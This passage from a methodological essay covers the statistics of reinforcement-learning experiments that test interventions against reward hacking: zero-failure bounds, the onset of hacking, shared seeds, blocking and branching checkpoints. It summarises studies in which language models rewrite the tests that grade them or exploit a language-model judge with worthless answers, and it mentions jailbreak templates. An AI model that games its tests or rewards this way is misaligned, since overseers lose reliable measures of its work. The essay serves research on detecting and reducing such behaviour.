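Rare failures are expensive to study because the absolute difference is small even when the relative improvement is large. By the formula, detecting a halving of the failure rate from 90 to 45 per cent takes 14 runs per arm, but detecting a halving from 10 to 5 per cent takes 432. At $60 a run, detecting the drop from 5 to 1 per cent in the table would cost about $34,000. Teams can avoid much of this expense by testing interventions where untreated runs nearly always fail, for instance on problems too hard for the model to solve honestly. They then have to argue separately that the result also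 holds in ordinary training, where failures are rarer and may have other causes.

### What a clean set of runs rules out

An intervention may produce no failures at all. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure probability that the data leave plausible, as a one-sided 95 per cent bound:

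$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well above about 20 runs. After three runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is still 63 per cent, and after ten it is 26 per cent. Bringing the bound below 5 per cent takes 59 clean runs, and bringing it below 1 per cent takes 299.

The bootstrap can't give such a bound. When Jiang and colleagues trained six seeds for longer under HACKTRACE's penalty at a weight of 1, the cheating share between steps 260 and 360 was 0.0 per cent, with a bootstrap interval from 0.0 to 0.0. But six clean runs are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39 per cent. The Wilson interval, which *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses for its 50 seeds, can handle zero counts. For zero failures in 50 seeds, its upper limit is 7.1 per cent, compared with 5.8 from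 the formula above, mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5 per cent at each end.

Showing that a method reduces failures is much easier than showing that it is safe. If untreated runs are known to fail 60 per cent of the time, a method with no effect would produce ten runs without a failure only about once in 10,000 experiments, so ten such runs are strong evidence of an improvement. But they can't rule out that the method still leaves one model in four failing.

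### Rare failing runs and rare failures within a run

Testing each model on more problems can replace training more models when failures are spread across models rather than concentrated in a few. Suppose a method produces models that cheat on 1 per cent of problems on average. If every model cheats on 1 per cent of problems, a team that tests a single model on 300 problems has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, and with 1,000 problems it would see about ten. If instead one model in 100 cheats on every problem and the rest never do, a team that trains three models has a 97 per cent chance of seeing no cheating, however many problems it uses.

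The zero-failure formula applies to both, but $n$ counts problems in the first case and runs in the second. Pooling 1,000 problems from each of three models with no failures gives an apparent bound of 0.1 per cent, but with only three runs of the training method, the bound on the share of runs that fail is still 63 per cent.

A company checking one particular model before release can run as many test problems as it likes. It still has to choose problems that would reveal the behaviour, because a model that cheats only in long tasks will pass any number of short ones.

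### Graded rates

Classifying each run as failed or not discards information about how badly it failed and when. Analyzing the cheating rate itself keeps some of that information and avoids the noisy classifications that Reveron-Fonseca found when runs finished near a threshold. In Jiang and colleagues' ten-seed experiment, the average gap was 67 points without the penalty and 22 with it. Welch's t-test on the gaps gives a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.07 for a test on the count of hacking runs.

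A collapsed model still gets a perfect score on the gap. The share of problems on which a model passes every test avoids this flaw, because in this environment a model can score well on it only by solving problems properly. This share averaged 1 per cent without the penalty and 28.5 per cent with it (p-value about 0.0002). The penalty clearly changed the results of training, even though the count of hacking runs alone was inconclusive.

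Graded rates add little to the verdict when every run finishes near 0 or near 100. They also bring back the problems of tests on means. Colas and colleagues simulated outcomes split evenly between two peaks. When only one run in ten fails, the split is much more lopsided, so the false positive rates they found may not apply.

### The step at which the behaviour appears

Two arms that end with similar numbers of failures can also differ in the step at which runs start to fail. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. Their 325 runs on coding problems took about 9,000 GPU hours, and onset varied considerably between repeats of the same training recipe. For eight recipes with ten runs each, they repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by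 23.5 per cent on average. One recipe showed zero difference, probably because all its runs received the same onset value. Without that recipe, the average is 27 per cent.

A run that is still clean when training stops has no observed onset. We know only that any onset would come after that point. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Deng and colleagues set the onset of these runs to the last training step. This leaves the median unchanged as long as most runs do hack, but it makes averages too low and treats a run that would never hack like one that was about to start.

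Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who outlive a study, uses a censored run for as long as it was observed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still clean after step $t$ is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ runs start hacking at step $t_i$ and $n_i$ runs were still clean and in training just before it. A run that crashes at step 100 counts in $n_i$ until then and drops out afterwards. The log-rank test compares two arms by asking, at each onset, how likely it was to fall in either arm given the runs still clean.

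In an invented example, four of five untreated runs start hacking, at steps 40, 60, 80 and 120, and two of five treated runs do, at steps 90 and 150. The other four runs are still clean at step 200. Fisher's test on the final counts gives a p-value of 0.52. The log-rank test gives about 0.10 because it also uses timing, and the untreated runs failed earlier. That is still not significant. The log-rank test's power depends on the number of onsets rather than the number of runs, and detecting an intervention that halves the risk of onset at every step takes about 65 onsets across the two arms.

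Onset also needs a precise definition. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models write access to the function that tested their code. In all five seeds, both models often tried to rewrite the tests during the first ten steps and mostly failed. The attempts then became less common, and successful hacking became dominant after about step 25. "First appears" could mean step 1 or step 25, depending on whether failed attempts count. A team without a reliable label for each answer can look for a divergence between rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hacking as starting when the training reward keeps rising while a clean reward levels off or falls.

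An intervention can delay hacking without preventing it. One that moves onset from step 100 to step 190 of a 200-step run looks good on this endpoint, but its advantage may vanish if training continues. The delay is useful if the team watches for hacking and stops training when it starts. Deng and colleagues judged different orderings of the training problems on that basis, by how well the model solved problems before onset. Here too, a team should report collapse as a separate outcome, because treating a collapsed run as censored assumes that it would otherwise have hacked at the same rate as the others.

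### The worst tenth of runs

A team worried mainly about its worst models can compare the arms on the average of the worst tenth of runs, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. This measure focuses on runs that the interquartile mean drops. Its drawback is that the other nine tenths of the runs serve only to identify which runs are the worst. With ten runs, the worst tenth is a single run, and there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten belongs to the worst tenth of the population. Averaging over ten runs from the tail takes 100 runs.

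A tolerance bound supports a weaker claim with fewer runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which are ranges that contain, with a given confidence, a given share of all the agents an algorithm would produce. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, this range does not shrink to a point as runs are added. For a one-sided bound, the calculation is the same as for clean runs. With 29 runs, a team can be 95 per cent confident that at least nine tenths of future models will cheat no more than the worst of the 29. With ten runs, the team can have the same confidence for only about three quarters of future models.

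## Common random numbers, or giving both arms the same seeds

Comparing two arms takes many runs because results vary by chance from run to run. Simulation researchers remove some of this variation by using the same random numbers in both arms, a method known as common random numbers. For example, a team can train seeds 1 to 10 both with and without an intervention, then subtract the two results for each seed, which cancels any chance variation the two runs share. How many runs this saves depends on the correlation between the arms' outcomes on the same seed, which has ranged from about zero to 0.99 in RL experiments.

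### The variance of a paired difference

Let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviations of the two arms across seeds, and $\rho$ the seed correlation. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_0$. Averaging over $n$ shared seeds divides the result by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}.$$

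With separate seeds, the covariance is zero, so the last term disappears. Both designs estimate the same $\Delta$ without bias, because each arm still samples from the whole population of seeds.

If the arms have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance becomes $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. A correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces the number of runs needed by 30 per cent, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 90 per cent. The table applies this formula to a 2-point effect when runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, with a significance level of 0.05 and 80 per cent power.

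| Seed correlation | Standard error, relative to separate seeds | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.14 | 128 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 10 |

A t-test would need about 12 pairs in the last row, because ten differences give only a rough estimate of their standard deviation. In the invented coding example with three runs per arm, pairing cut the standard error from 21.6 points to 5, but the seed correlation there was above 0.99.

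Pairing also removes less variance when the arms have unequal spreads. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points in the untreated runs but only 5 in the treated runs, because the intervention nearly eliminates cheating. Even a perfect correlation would remove only 47 per cent of the variance. If the intervention brings every run to exactly zero, pairing removes nothing, because the treated arm has no variation to match.

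### The cost of pairing a few runs

A paired test turns ten runs into five differences and estimates the scatter from those five numbers. This leaves 4 degrees of freedom, compared with 8 for two independent groups of five. The multiplier for a 95 per cent interval rises from 2.306 to 2.776, so if the seed correlation is zero, the interval is about 20 per cent wider than an unpaired test would give. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58 with three pairs, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten.

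This drawback comes from the analysis, not from sharing the seeds. A team can train both arms on the same seeds and still use Welch's test, which ignores the pairing. The test's false positive rate will then be somewhat below the nominal rate if the correlation between arms is positive, and above it if the correlation is negative. At a correlation of −0.3, a nominal rate of 5 per cent becomes about 8 or 9 per cent. The team should choose between the two tests in advance.

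### Keeping the random numbers in step

LibreTexts' *Common Design Elements* notes that high variance can hide a real difference between two simulated scenarios. In *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, Glasserman and Yao (1992) worked out when sharing random numbers is sure to help. They point out that the person running the simulation controls the covariance, while the two systems determine the variances.

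One of their conditions is monotonicity, which means that both systems respond in the same direction to a change in the random inputs. For example, in two simulated shops, one with a slow cashier and one with a fast cashier, a random number that gives a customer a large basket lengthens the queue in both. When both outcomes rise with the same independent random numbers, their covariance cannot be negative, so sharing the numbers cannot raise the variance of the difference between the outcomes. The other condition is continuity, which means that similar inputs give similar outcomes. Continuity matters most when the two systems differ only slightly.

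Simulators can make each input increase with the random number that generates it by using inversion, which turns a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 into the value below which a share $u$ of the distribution lies. A larger number then always gives a longer service time. Glasserman and Yao prove that if every step from random number to outcome is increasing, and each number may depend only on its counterpart in the other simulation, then using identical numbers gives the largest possible covariance between the two outcomes.

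Each random number also has to serve the same purpose in both simulations, which simulation researchers call synchronisation. Suppose the program for the two shops draws all its numbers from one sequence as it needs them. The fast cashier finishes serving a customer earlier, so the program may draw the next service time before the next arrival time instead of after it. From then on, numbers that set arrival times in one shop set service times in the other. Using separate sequences, or streams, for arrivals and service times prevents this. Glasserman and Yao advise looking at what happens when events change order.

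Sharing random numbers can also increase the variance of a comparison. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found this in simulations of a typical inventory model, where sharing made the two policies' results negatively correlated. The variance usually, but not always, fell most when each random input had its own stream and the policies shared all the streams.

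Neural network training satisfies neither condition in any obvious way. A larger random number doesn't make a better model, and small changes can have large effects. The correlation could also be negative. On a seed where the model discovers a hack early, the untreated run could end badly while the treated run ends well, because the penalty stopped the hack before it became established. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee a positive correlation between training runs, so researchers have to measure it.

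### One global seed is often not enough

Synchronisation fails easily in RL code, because many programs set a single global seed at the start. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a researcher testing the effect of adding an output head that predicts the next state to a network. The researcher trains 30 agents with the head and 30 without it on Puddle World, a small navigation task, using the same seeds. The larger network needs more random numbers for its initial weights, so by the time the program picks a starting position, the two agents' random number generators are at different points in their sequences. Two agents with the same seed therefore start in different places and learn from very different data.

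As in the shop, the remedy is to use one random number generator for the agent and another for the environment. The two agents would then share their starting positions and any other randomness that doesn't depend on their actions. Patterson and colleagues write that the agents would receive exactly the same observations, but that is too strong, because the agents' own actions soon affect what they see.

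Nagarajan and colleagues went further in their deterministic version of DQN. They used separate seeded random number generators for exploratory actions, for sampling past experience for each update, and for choosing the number of idle moves at the start of each game. Exploratory actions therefore occurred at the same time steps in every run, whatever the rest of the program did.

Safety interventions for language models can also put the two arms' random numbers out of step. A language-model monitor may draw random numbers when it writes its verdict, and a filter that discards flagged answers may draw extra prompts to replace them. If those draws come from the generator that also samples the policy's answers, the arms diverge at the first extra draw. A robust solution is to give each draw its own seed, computed from the run's seed, the draw's purpose, the training step, the prompt and the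 answer's number. An extra draw then can't shift the others.

Patterson and colleagues recommend paired comparisons in general, and suggest plotting the difference between two algorithms with an interval around it. On Mountain Car, the early learning curves of DQN and another algorithm, EQRC, look almost the same, but the plot of their difference is clearer. This doesn't by itself show that shared seeds helped, because checking whether two separate 95 per cent intervals overlap is stricter than necessary even for independent arms. With equal standard errors, it requires a difference about 41 per cent larger than an ordinary test does.

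### A simulated economy where pairing worked

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that pairing can work for whole training runs. The experiment used TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households all learn by RL. In one arm, the government learned to set taxes and spending. In the other, it also learned how large a basic income to pay every household. Sharma trained both arms on 22 shared seeds under each of three government objectives. The table gives the seed correlations for output and wealth inequality, and 95 per cent intervals for the effect of the basic income on wealth inequality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1.

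| Government's objective | Correlation, output | Correlation, wealth inequality | Effect on inequality, paired interval | Effect on inequality, unpaired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise output | 0.92 | 0.68 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |

Under two of the three objectives, the interval excludes zero only when the analysis pairs runs by seed. With the mixed objective, the paired interval is less than a quarter as wide as the unpaired one, and matching that width without pairing would take about 21 times as many seeds. A researcher who ignored the shared seeds would report the same point estimates, but with the unpaired intervals.

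Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few fiscal regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that the basic income only makes small adjustments within it. As evidence, the paper divides the gap between the two arms on the same seed by the typical distance of results from the average across seeds. The median ratio is between 6 and 15 per cent for output and between 52 and 67 per cent for wealth inequality.

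These ratios are mostly another way of expressing the correlations. If seeds had no shared effect and outcomes were bell-shaped, the ratio would be about 120 per cent. Any high correlation would lower it, whether or not distinct regimes exist. The seed also controlled the economy's initial conditions and random shocks, so some of the correlation may come from measuring both policies under similar circumstances rather than from similar learning. The study covers one simulator and one intervention, and Sharma leaves open how far the result applies to others.

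### Correlations near zero

Reveron-Fonseca also trained both arms on shared seeds when comparing agents with and without memory on small grid worlds. The paper doesn't report a seed correlation, so the one below is calculated from its summary figures.

The standard deviations across 30 seeds were 8.7 points with memory and 8.2 without. The paired 95 per cent interval for the gap ran from 20.8 to 29.5 points, so its half-width was 4.35 points and its standard error about 4.35/1.96 = 2.22. Multiplying by $\sqrt{30}$ gives a standard deviation of 12.16 points for a single paired difference. Solving the variance formula for the correlation then gives

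$$\rho = \frac{8.7^2 + 8.2^2 - 12.16^2}{2 \times 8.7 \times 8.2} \approx -0.03.$$

With only thirty pairs, the estimated correlation of −0.03 is imprecise. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, but it is clearly outside the range that Sharma found. Evaluation noise makes an observed correlation closer to zero than the true one, but correcting for the noise in both arms only changes the estimate to about −0.05. The experiment was therefore about as precise as it would have been with separate seeds and the same number of runs.

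This was a hard test for common random numbers because the two arms used different networks. The arms shared the order of the training maps and the random numbers for choosing actions, but a network with a memory cell can't have the same initial weights as one without. Changing the reward doesn't change the network, so the arms should then share more of what the seed determines.

Jiang and colleagues made a change of that kind in their small penalty experiment, which used the same ten seeds in both arms. The correlation between the paired gaps, calculated from the 20 published results, is −0.08. With only ten pairs and mostly all-or-nothing outcomes, the data rule out little besides a very high correlation.

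In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) measured how a shared start affects deep RL runs. They trained an agent to control simulated bodies from camera images on the five tasks where its results varied most. For each task, they made ten combinations of initial weights and first experience, and started two runs from each combination. All other randomness was independent between the two runs. The correlation between their scores was close to zero on every task and fluctuated around zero during training, even though the runs didn't differ by an intervention. This result applies only to sharing initial weights and first experience, not to sharing a seed that also fixes later randomness.

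Bjorck and colleagues found a more effective way to reduce the variance. Some runs failed because the network's outputs grew so large that the actions stuck at their limits and learning nearly stopped. Preventing this, along with a few other changes, cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. Sharing seeds would save as many runs only if the correlation between the arms were about 0.89. These changes alter the training method, so a team has to apply them to both arms, and its conclusions then concern the more stable method.

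### How quickly two runs part

Experiments that change almost nothing help explain the low correlations. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with every random number fixed, but changed one weight in the second run by the smallest amount that the computer could represent. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the models were still different, although both were right about 90 per cent of the time.

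They then varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.26 when everything varied. When they fixed the initial weights and let the data order, image alterations and GPU arithmetic vary, the standard deviation fell only to 0.22, and by another measure of performance it did not fall at all. In this setting, once anything differs between two runs, sharing the rest of the randomness helps very little.

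Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when this sensitivity ends. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, altered one slightly, and trained both with identical random numbers and deterministic software. They then measured how much the error rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, called a barrier, indicates that the copies reached different solutions. Altering a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same alterations made 0.5 per cent of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only very large alterations, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier.

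Training that starts from an existing model, as language model RL usually does, was far more stable in these experiments. This favours common random numbers, but the stability depended on the task. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT, an older language model, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two tasks. OLMo, a larger model, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

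The two studies seem to disagree about timing. Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation when they fixed all randomness for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data. This is probably because they let the randomness vary for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues altered the weights once and then kept everything identical. The studies also measured different things, and two models can differ in accuracy without a barrier between them. A safety intervention is more like the continuing variation in Summers and Dinneen's study, because a penalty alters the updates throughout the run.

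Both studies used supervised learning, where two models still see the same examples after they diverge. In RL, a different action leads to different data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained DQN in a version of Breakout that sometimes ignores the chosen action and repeats the previous one. When the pattern of repeats differed between runs, the agents reached different states almost immediately. The same exploratory action at the same time step then had a different effect, so sharing seeds for exploration and for sampling past experience no longer helped.

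In ordinary Breakout, agents that differed only in GPU rounding diverged much later and ended closer together than agents with different initial weights, so sharing seeds can still have some benefit when the other differences between runs are tiny. The researchers listed combining deterministic training with paired tests as future work.

### When a seed leaves a lasting mark

Shared seeds help when they fix something that training doesn't erase. Suppose half of all seeds lead a model to hack in either arm. Hacking models cheat on 80 per cent of problems without an intervention and 60 per cent with it, and the other models never cheat, so the intervention lowers the average cheating rate from 40 to 30 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points with ten separate seeds per arm, but only about 3 with ten shared seeds, because every paired difference is either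 20 or 0.

The example works because the intervention doesn't affect which seeds hack, much as the basic income in Sharma's economy may have left the fiscal regime unchanged. But many safety interventions are meant to prevent hacking. If a penalty makes some hacking runs honest, and chance determines which ones, the two arms become less correlated and pairing helps less. Common random numbers are therefore better suited to measuring small adjustments than to testing whether an intervention changes the kind of model that training produces.

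A team can check in a pilot whether its seeds have a lasting effect, without training the second arm. It trains several seeds twice in the same arm, with a trivial change that affects only rounding, such as dividing each batch differently, and calculates the correlation between the repeats. An intervention disturbs training much more than rounding does, so the correlation between arms is unlikely to be higher. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, trivial changes in batch handling affected failure disclosure almost as much as a new seed did, so the check would suggest little benefit from sharing seeds for that outcome. An exact repeat with deterministic software would not work, because it gives a correlation of 1 however sensitive training is.

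### What two language model runs can share

Two arms of a language model experiment normally start from the same weights. If the team trains only an adapter, a small set of added matrices, the arms can share its random starting values. They can also share the prompt order and the random numbers used to pick each word. With deterministic software, both arms then produce identical answers in the first training step, and the arms stay identical until the intervention changes a reward or removes an answer.

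Two arms with the same seeds may diverge early in training. In Wong and colleagues' first benchmark, the starting model used the loophole or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so a hack would appear about once every four steps. Even an intervention with a perfect monitor, which acts only on real hacks, would therefore make the arms differ after roughly 2 per cent of the 200 steps. A penalty based on a monitor's graded suspicion score would make them differ in the first step.

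Once the two arms' weights differ, their sampled text soon differs too. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a random number to choose each token according to the model's probabilities. With the same random number, both arms pick the same token unless the number falls where their probabilities disagree. The chance of a mismatch is at least the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one arm's distribution into the other's. If that amount is 1 per cent at each token, the chance that both arms produce the same 500-token answer is at most $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7 per cent. If it is 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 61 per cent. After the first mismatch, the two models are continuing different texts, so they use each later random number to choose a token in a different context.

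Real models can diverge because of even smaller differences. In Xin and colleagues' test, rounding alone changed the wording of most answers. Sharing sampling numbers is therefore likely to make the arms similar early in training but have little effect after that.

A shared prompt order lasts longer, because it doesn't depend on what the models write. Both arms get the same problems at step 150 even if their answers no longer have anything in common. But this may not correlate the final results. The grid-world agents shared the order of their training maps without any visible benefit. The sample of training data may matter more than its order. In the hardest of Sahu and Pandey's corrections to a web agent, the batch of data mattered far more than the seed. A team that draws fresh data for each run should give both arms the same draw. If every run uses the same fixed dataset, the choice of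 data adds no variance between runs for pairing to remove.

Sharing seeds takes no extra training, so a team might as well do it, but it should calculate its sample size assuming no correlation between paired runs ($\rho = 0$) unless it has measured a higher correlation for the same endpoint and a similar intervention. A small pilot isn't enough to measure this, because even if the true correlation is zero, ten pairs will often give an estimate as high as 0.3 or as low as −0.3. Planning on 0.3 would then give the experiment 30 per cent fewer runs than it needs. Sharing a partly trained checkpoint gives the arms much more history in common than sharing a seed does.

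### Shared test items are a different matter

Giving both arms the same test problems reduces noise much more dependably than giving them the same training seeds. A hard problem is hard for most models, so its difficulty largely cancels in the comparison. Testing also doesn't change the weights, so the effect of sharing problems can't fade or grow as the effect of sharing seeds can during training.

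In the grid-world experiment, both kinds of agent played the same 64 maps, which required no extra runs. If the agents without memory had played a separate random set of 64, the luck of that draw would have raised the standard error of the gap between the two kinds of agent from 2.2 points to about 4.4.

However, sharing test problems doesn't reduce the variance between trained models. With three runs per arm and scores that vary between runs as much as the failure disclosure scores did, the difference between arms has a standard error of about 14 points. Using separate tests that added an error of 3 points would raise the total only to 14.3, so sharing the test hardly helps. Sharing helps more when training gives nearly the same score every time and the test is short.

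Sharing the random numbers used during testing is less useful than sharing the problems. Reveron-Fonseca gave both agents the same random numbers for choosing actions on each map. If this had made them lucky and unlucky together, the noise variance of their difference would have been smaller than the sum of their separate noise variances. It was slightly larger, at 0.2111 compared with 0.2091 (0.0778 plus 0.1313). The shared numbers cancelled no noise, presumably because two different policies turn the same random number into different actions.

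## Blocking and branching from shared checkpoints

Besides a random seed, runs can share a starting checkpoint (a saved set of weights), an environment, or a reward model and cluster. A group of runs that share such a condition is a block. In a randomised complete block design, a team runs every arm once in each block and compares the arms within blocks, so differences between blocks cancel. Pairs of runs with the same seed are the simplest blocks.

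### Four checkpoints and three arms

The usual model for the result of arm $i$ in block $j$ is a sum:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\tau_i$ the effect of the arm, $\beta_j$ the effect of the block and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ the noise of a single run. Every arm's mean over $b$ blocks contains the same block effects, so they cancel when we subtract one arm's mean from another's, and the difference has variance $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/b$. If each run started from its own randomly chosen checkpoint instead, the variance would be $2(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/b$.

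The table gives invented cheating rates, in per cent, for three arms that each start once from four separately pretrained checkpoints.

| Starting checkpoint | No intervention | Penalty | Prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 43 | 56 | 55 |
| B | 36 | 31 | 35 | 34 |
| C | 76 | 62 | 60 | 66 |
| D | 34 | 24 | 29 | 29 |
| Mean | 53 | 40 | 45 | 46 |

To estimate the run noise, the team predicts each result by adding its row mean and column mean and subtracting the overall mean. For checkpoint A without an intervention, the prediction is 55 + 53 − 46 = 62, which is 4 points too low. The squared errors add up to 138. Dividing by the 6 degrees of freedom (one less than the number of arms, times one less than the number of blocks) gives a variance of 23. Ignoring the checkpoints would give a variance of 320.

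The penalty lowers cheating by 13 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a fall of 5 with blocks, and from a fall of 42 to a rise of 16 without them. Blocking uses up a few degrees of freedom, so the interval would have been about 8 per cent wider than necessary if the checkpoints had made no difference. *Properties of permuted-block randomization in clinical trials* shows that a test that ignores the blocks is too conservative when results within a block are positively correlated. The same applies to a test that ignores the pairing of seeds.

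A team should randomize the order of the arms within each block and the machine that each arm uses. If it trained all its untreated runs, updated its software, and then trained the treated runs, it could not separate the effect of the update from that of the intervention. Reveron-Fonseca randomized the order of the arms within each seed. When a block fits only two of three arms, the team can rotate the arms so that each pair shares a block equally often.

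The statistical model assumes that an intervention shifts the result equally in every block. This assumption may be badly wrong for language models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, two checkpoints from one pretraining run both solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems, but the same RL with correct rewards raised one to 8.5 per cent and the other to 55 per cent in their best runs. Comparing best runs exaggerates the gap, but its size still suggests that the effect of training depends on the starting checkpoint. With only one run per arm in each block, the team can't distinguish such differences from noise between runs. A second run per arm in each block makes this possible.

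### Choosing the blocks

A good block is a condition that strongly affects the endpoint and that the team knows before training starts. The starting checkpoint often qualifies. In their study of pretraining runs, Chang and colleagues also looked for the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on each model. The same template was best for both models in 67 per cent of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in only 27 per cent of pairs that differed in the pretraining seed. The arms have to share the checkpoint itself, because sharing only the pretraining seed did little to make models alike.

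Clusters and software versions are worth blocking on because small changes in arithmetic greatly altered failure disclosure in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Environments and reward models can matter even more. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a language model as the only judge. Such judges sometimes accept a worthless answer, such as a lone opening bracket. The 24 core runs crossed four judges with two sets of problems and three seeds. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the model learned to exploit the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. On the hard problems, the model learned to exploit one judge in all three seeds and another in none. If the mix of judges differed between arms, a team could easily mistake a better judge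 for a successful intervention.

Lyu and colleagues also needed to vary how often the starting model produced each of 14 worthless patterns. They divided the patterns into three groups and used a Latin square to block on both seed and pattern group. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, depending on its group's dose. They rotated the doses between seeds, so every starting model was trained on all three doses and every pattern received each dose once. This let them separate the effect of the dose from the appeal of the pattern itself.

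### Branching from a partly trained run

A team can also create its own blocks. It trains a parent run to step $t$, saves it, and continues it several times with the intervention and several times without. Write the result of continuation $r$ in arm $a$ from parent $k$ as

$$Y_{akr} = \mu_a + S_k + I_{ak} + C_{akr}.$$

$S_k$ is the luck that the parent had before the branch, which both arms inherit. $I_{ak}$ allows the intervention to work better on some parents than on others, and $C_{akr}$ is the luck after the branch. With $K$ parents and $m$ continuations per arm from each, the difference between the arms has variance

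$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{K} + \frac{2\sigma_C^2}{Km},$$

where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the intervention's true effect across parents. The shared luck $S_k$ has cancelled. Branching also saves compute. Separate runs of $T$ steps cost $2mT$ steps for every $m$ runs per arm, while a parent and its branches cost $t + 2m(T-t)$, a saving of $(2m-1)t$.

The next table compares four ways to obtain ten finished models per arm when the branch comes halfway through training. It assumes standard deviations of 12 points for the random variation that runs share from before the branch, 5 for the random variation that arises after it, and 4 for how much the effect varies across parent checkpoints.

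| Design | Standard error of the effect (points) | Compute, in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate runs | 5.9 | 20 |
| 10 parents, 1 continuation per arm | 2.6 | 15 |
| 5 parents, 2 continuations per arm | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 1 parent, 10 continuations per arm | 4.6 | 10.5 |

The design in the last row has only one parent, so a team using it can't measure how the effect varies across parents. The standard error it calculates from its continuations would be 2.2 points, less than half the true figure. For a given amount of compute, the best number of continuations per arm is about $(\sigma_C/\sigma_\Delta)\sqrt{t/(T-t)}$, which is one in this example and about four if the branch comes nine tenths of the way through training.

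How much branching helps depends on how much of the variance between runs arises before the branch and how much after, a split that the table assumes. Bjorck and colleagues found no correlation between runs that shared only their initial weights and first experience, so a very early branch may remove almost none of the variance. Kwok and colleagues' supervised networks had become much less sensitive to perturbations by halfway through training. A pilot that checks whether seeds have a lasting effect can also measure the split. Under the table's assumptions, the correlation between two untreated continuations of the same parent would be 0.85.

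Each branch has to restore the optimiser's state as well as the weights, or the experiment will partly measure the effect of a restart. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) shows how strictly this can be done, though its experiment did not use RL. The intervention tripled weight decay, a pull of the weights towards zero, for 200 steps. The researchers ran three pairs of branches from each checkpoint. Each pair had one control and one intervention branch, which shared a seed and the same sequence of batches. They derived the seed from both the checkpoint and the repetition. Using the same seeds for every checkpoint would have given them all the same batches, so their results would not have been independent. Before measuring anything, the researchers ran control branches twice from early, middle and late checkpoints and required the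 results to match bit for bit.

### Experiments that branched

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds, producing the largest suite of parent models for such an experiment. To reduce gender bias, they trained every model for another 50,000 steps on text with the pronouns randomly swapped. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's pronoun preferences for 60 occupations and the occupations' real gender balance. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models, and the intervention lowered it by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001).

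Each pretraining run lasted two million steps and took about 1,728 hours on Google's AI chips, so a 50,000-step continuation took about 43 hours. All 25 continuations together used less compute than one new pretraining run. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 models from scratch on the altered text, which took about 43,000 hours, and the further drop in bias of 0.064 was not significant. The comparison using continuations is flawed, however, because the control models received no extra training. The difference of 0.162 therefore includes any effect that another 50,000 steps on ordinary text would have had.

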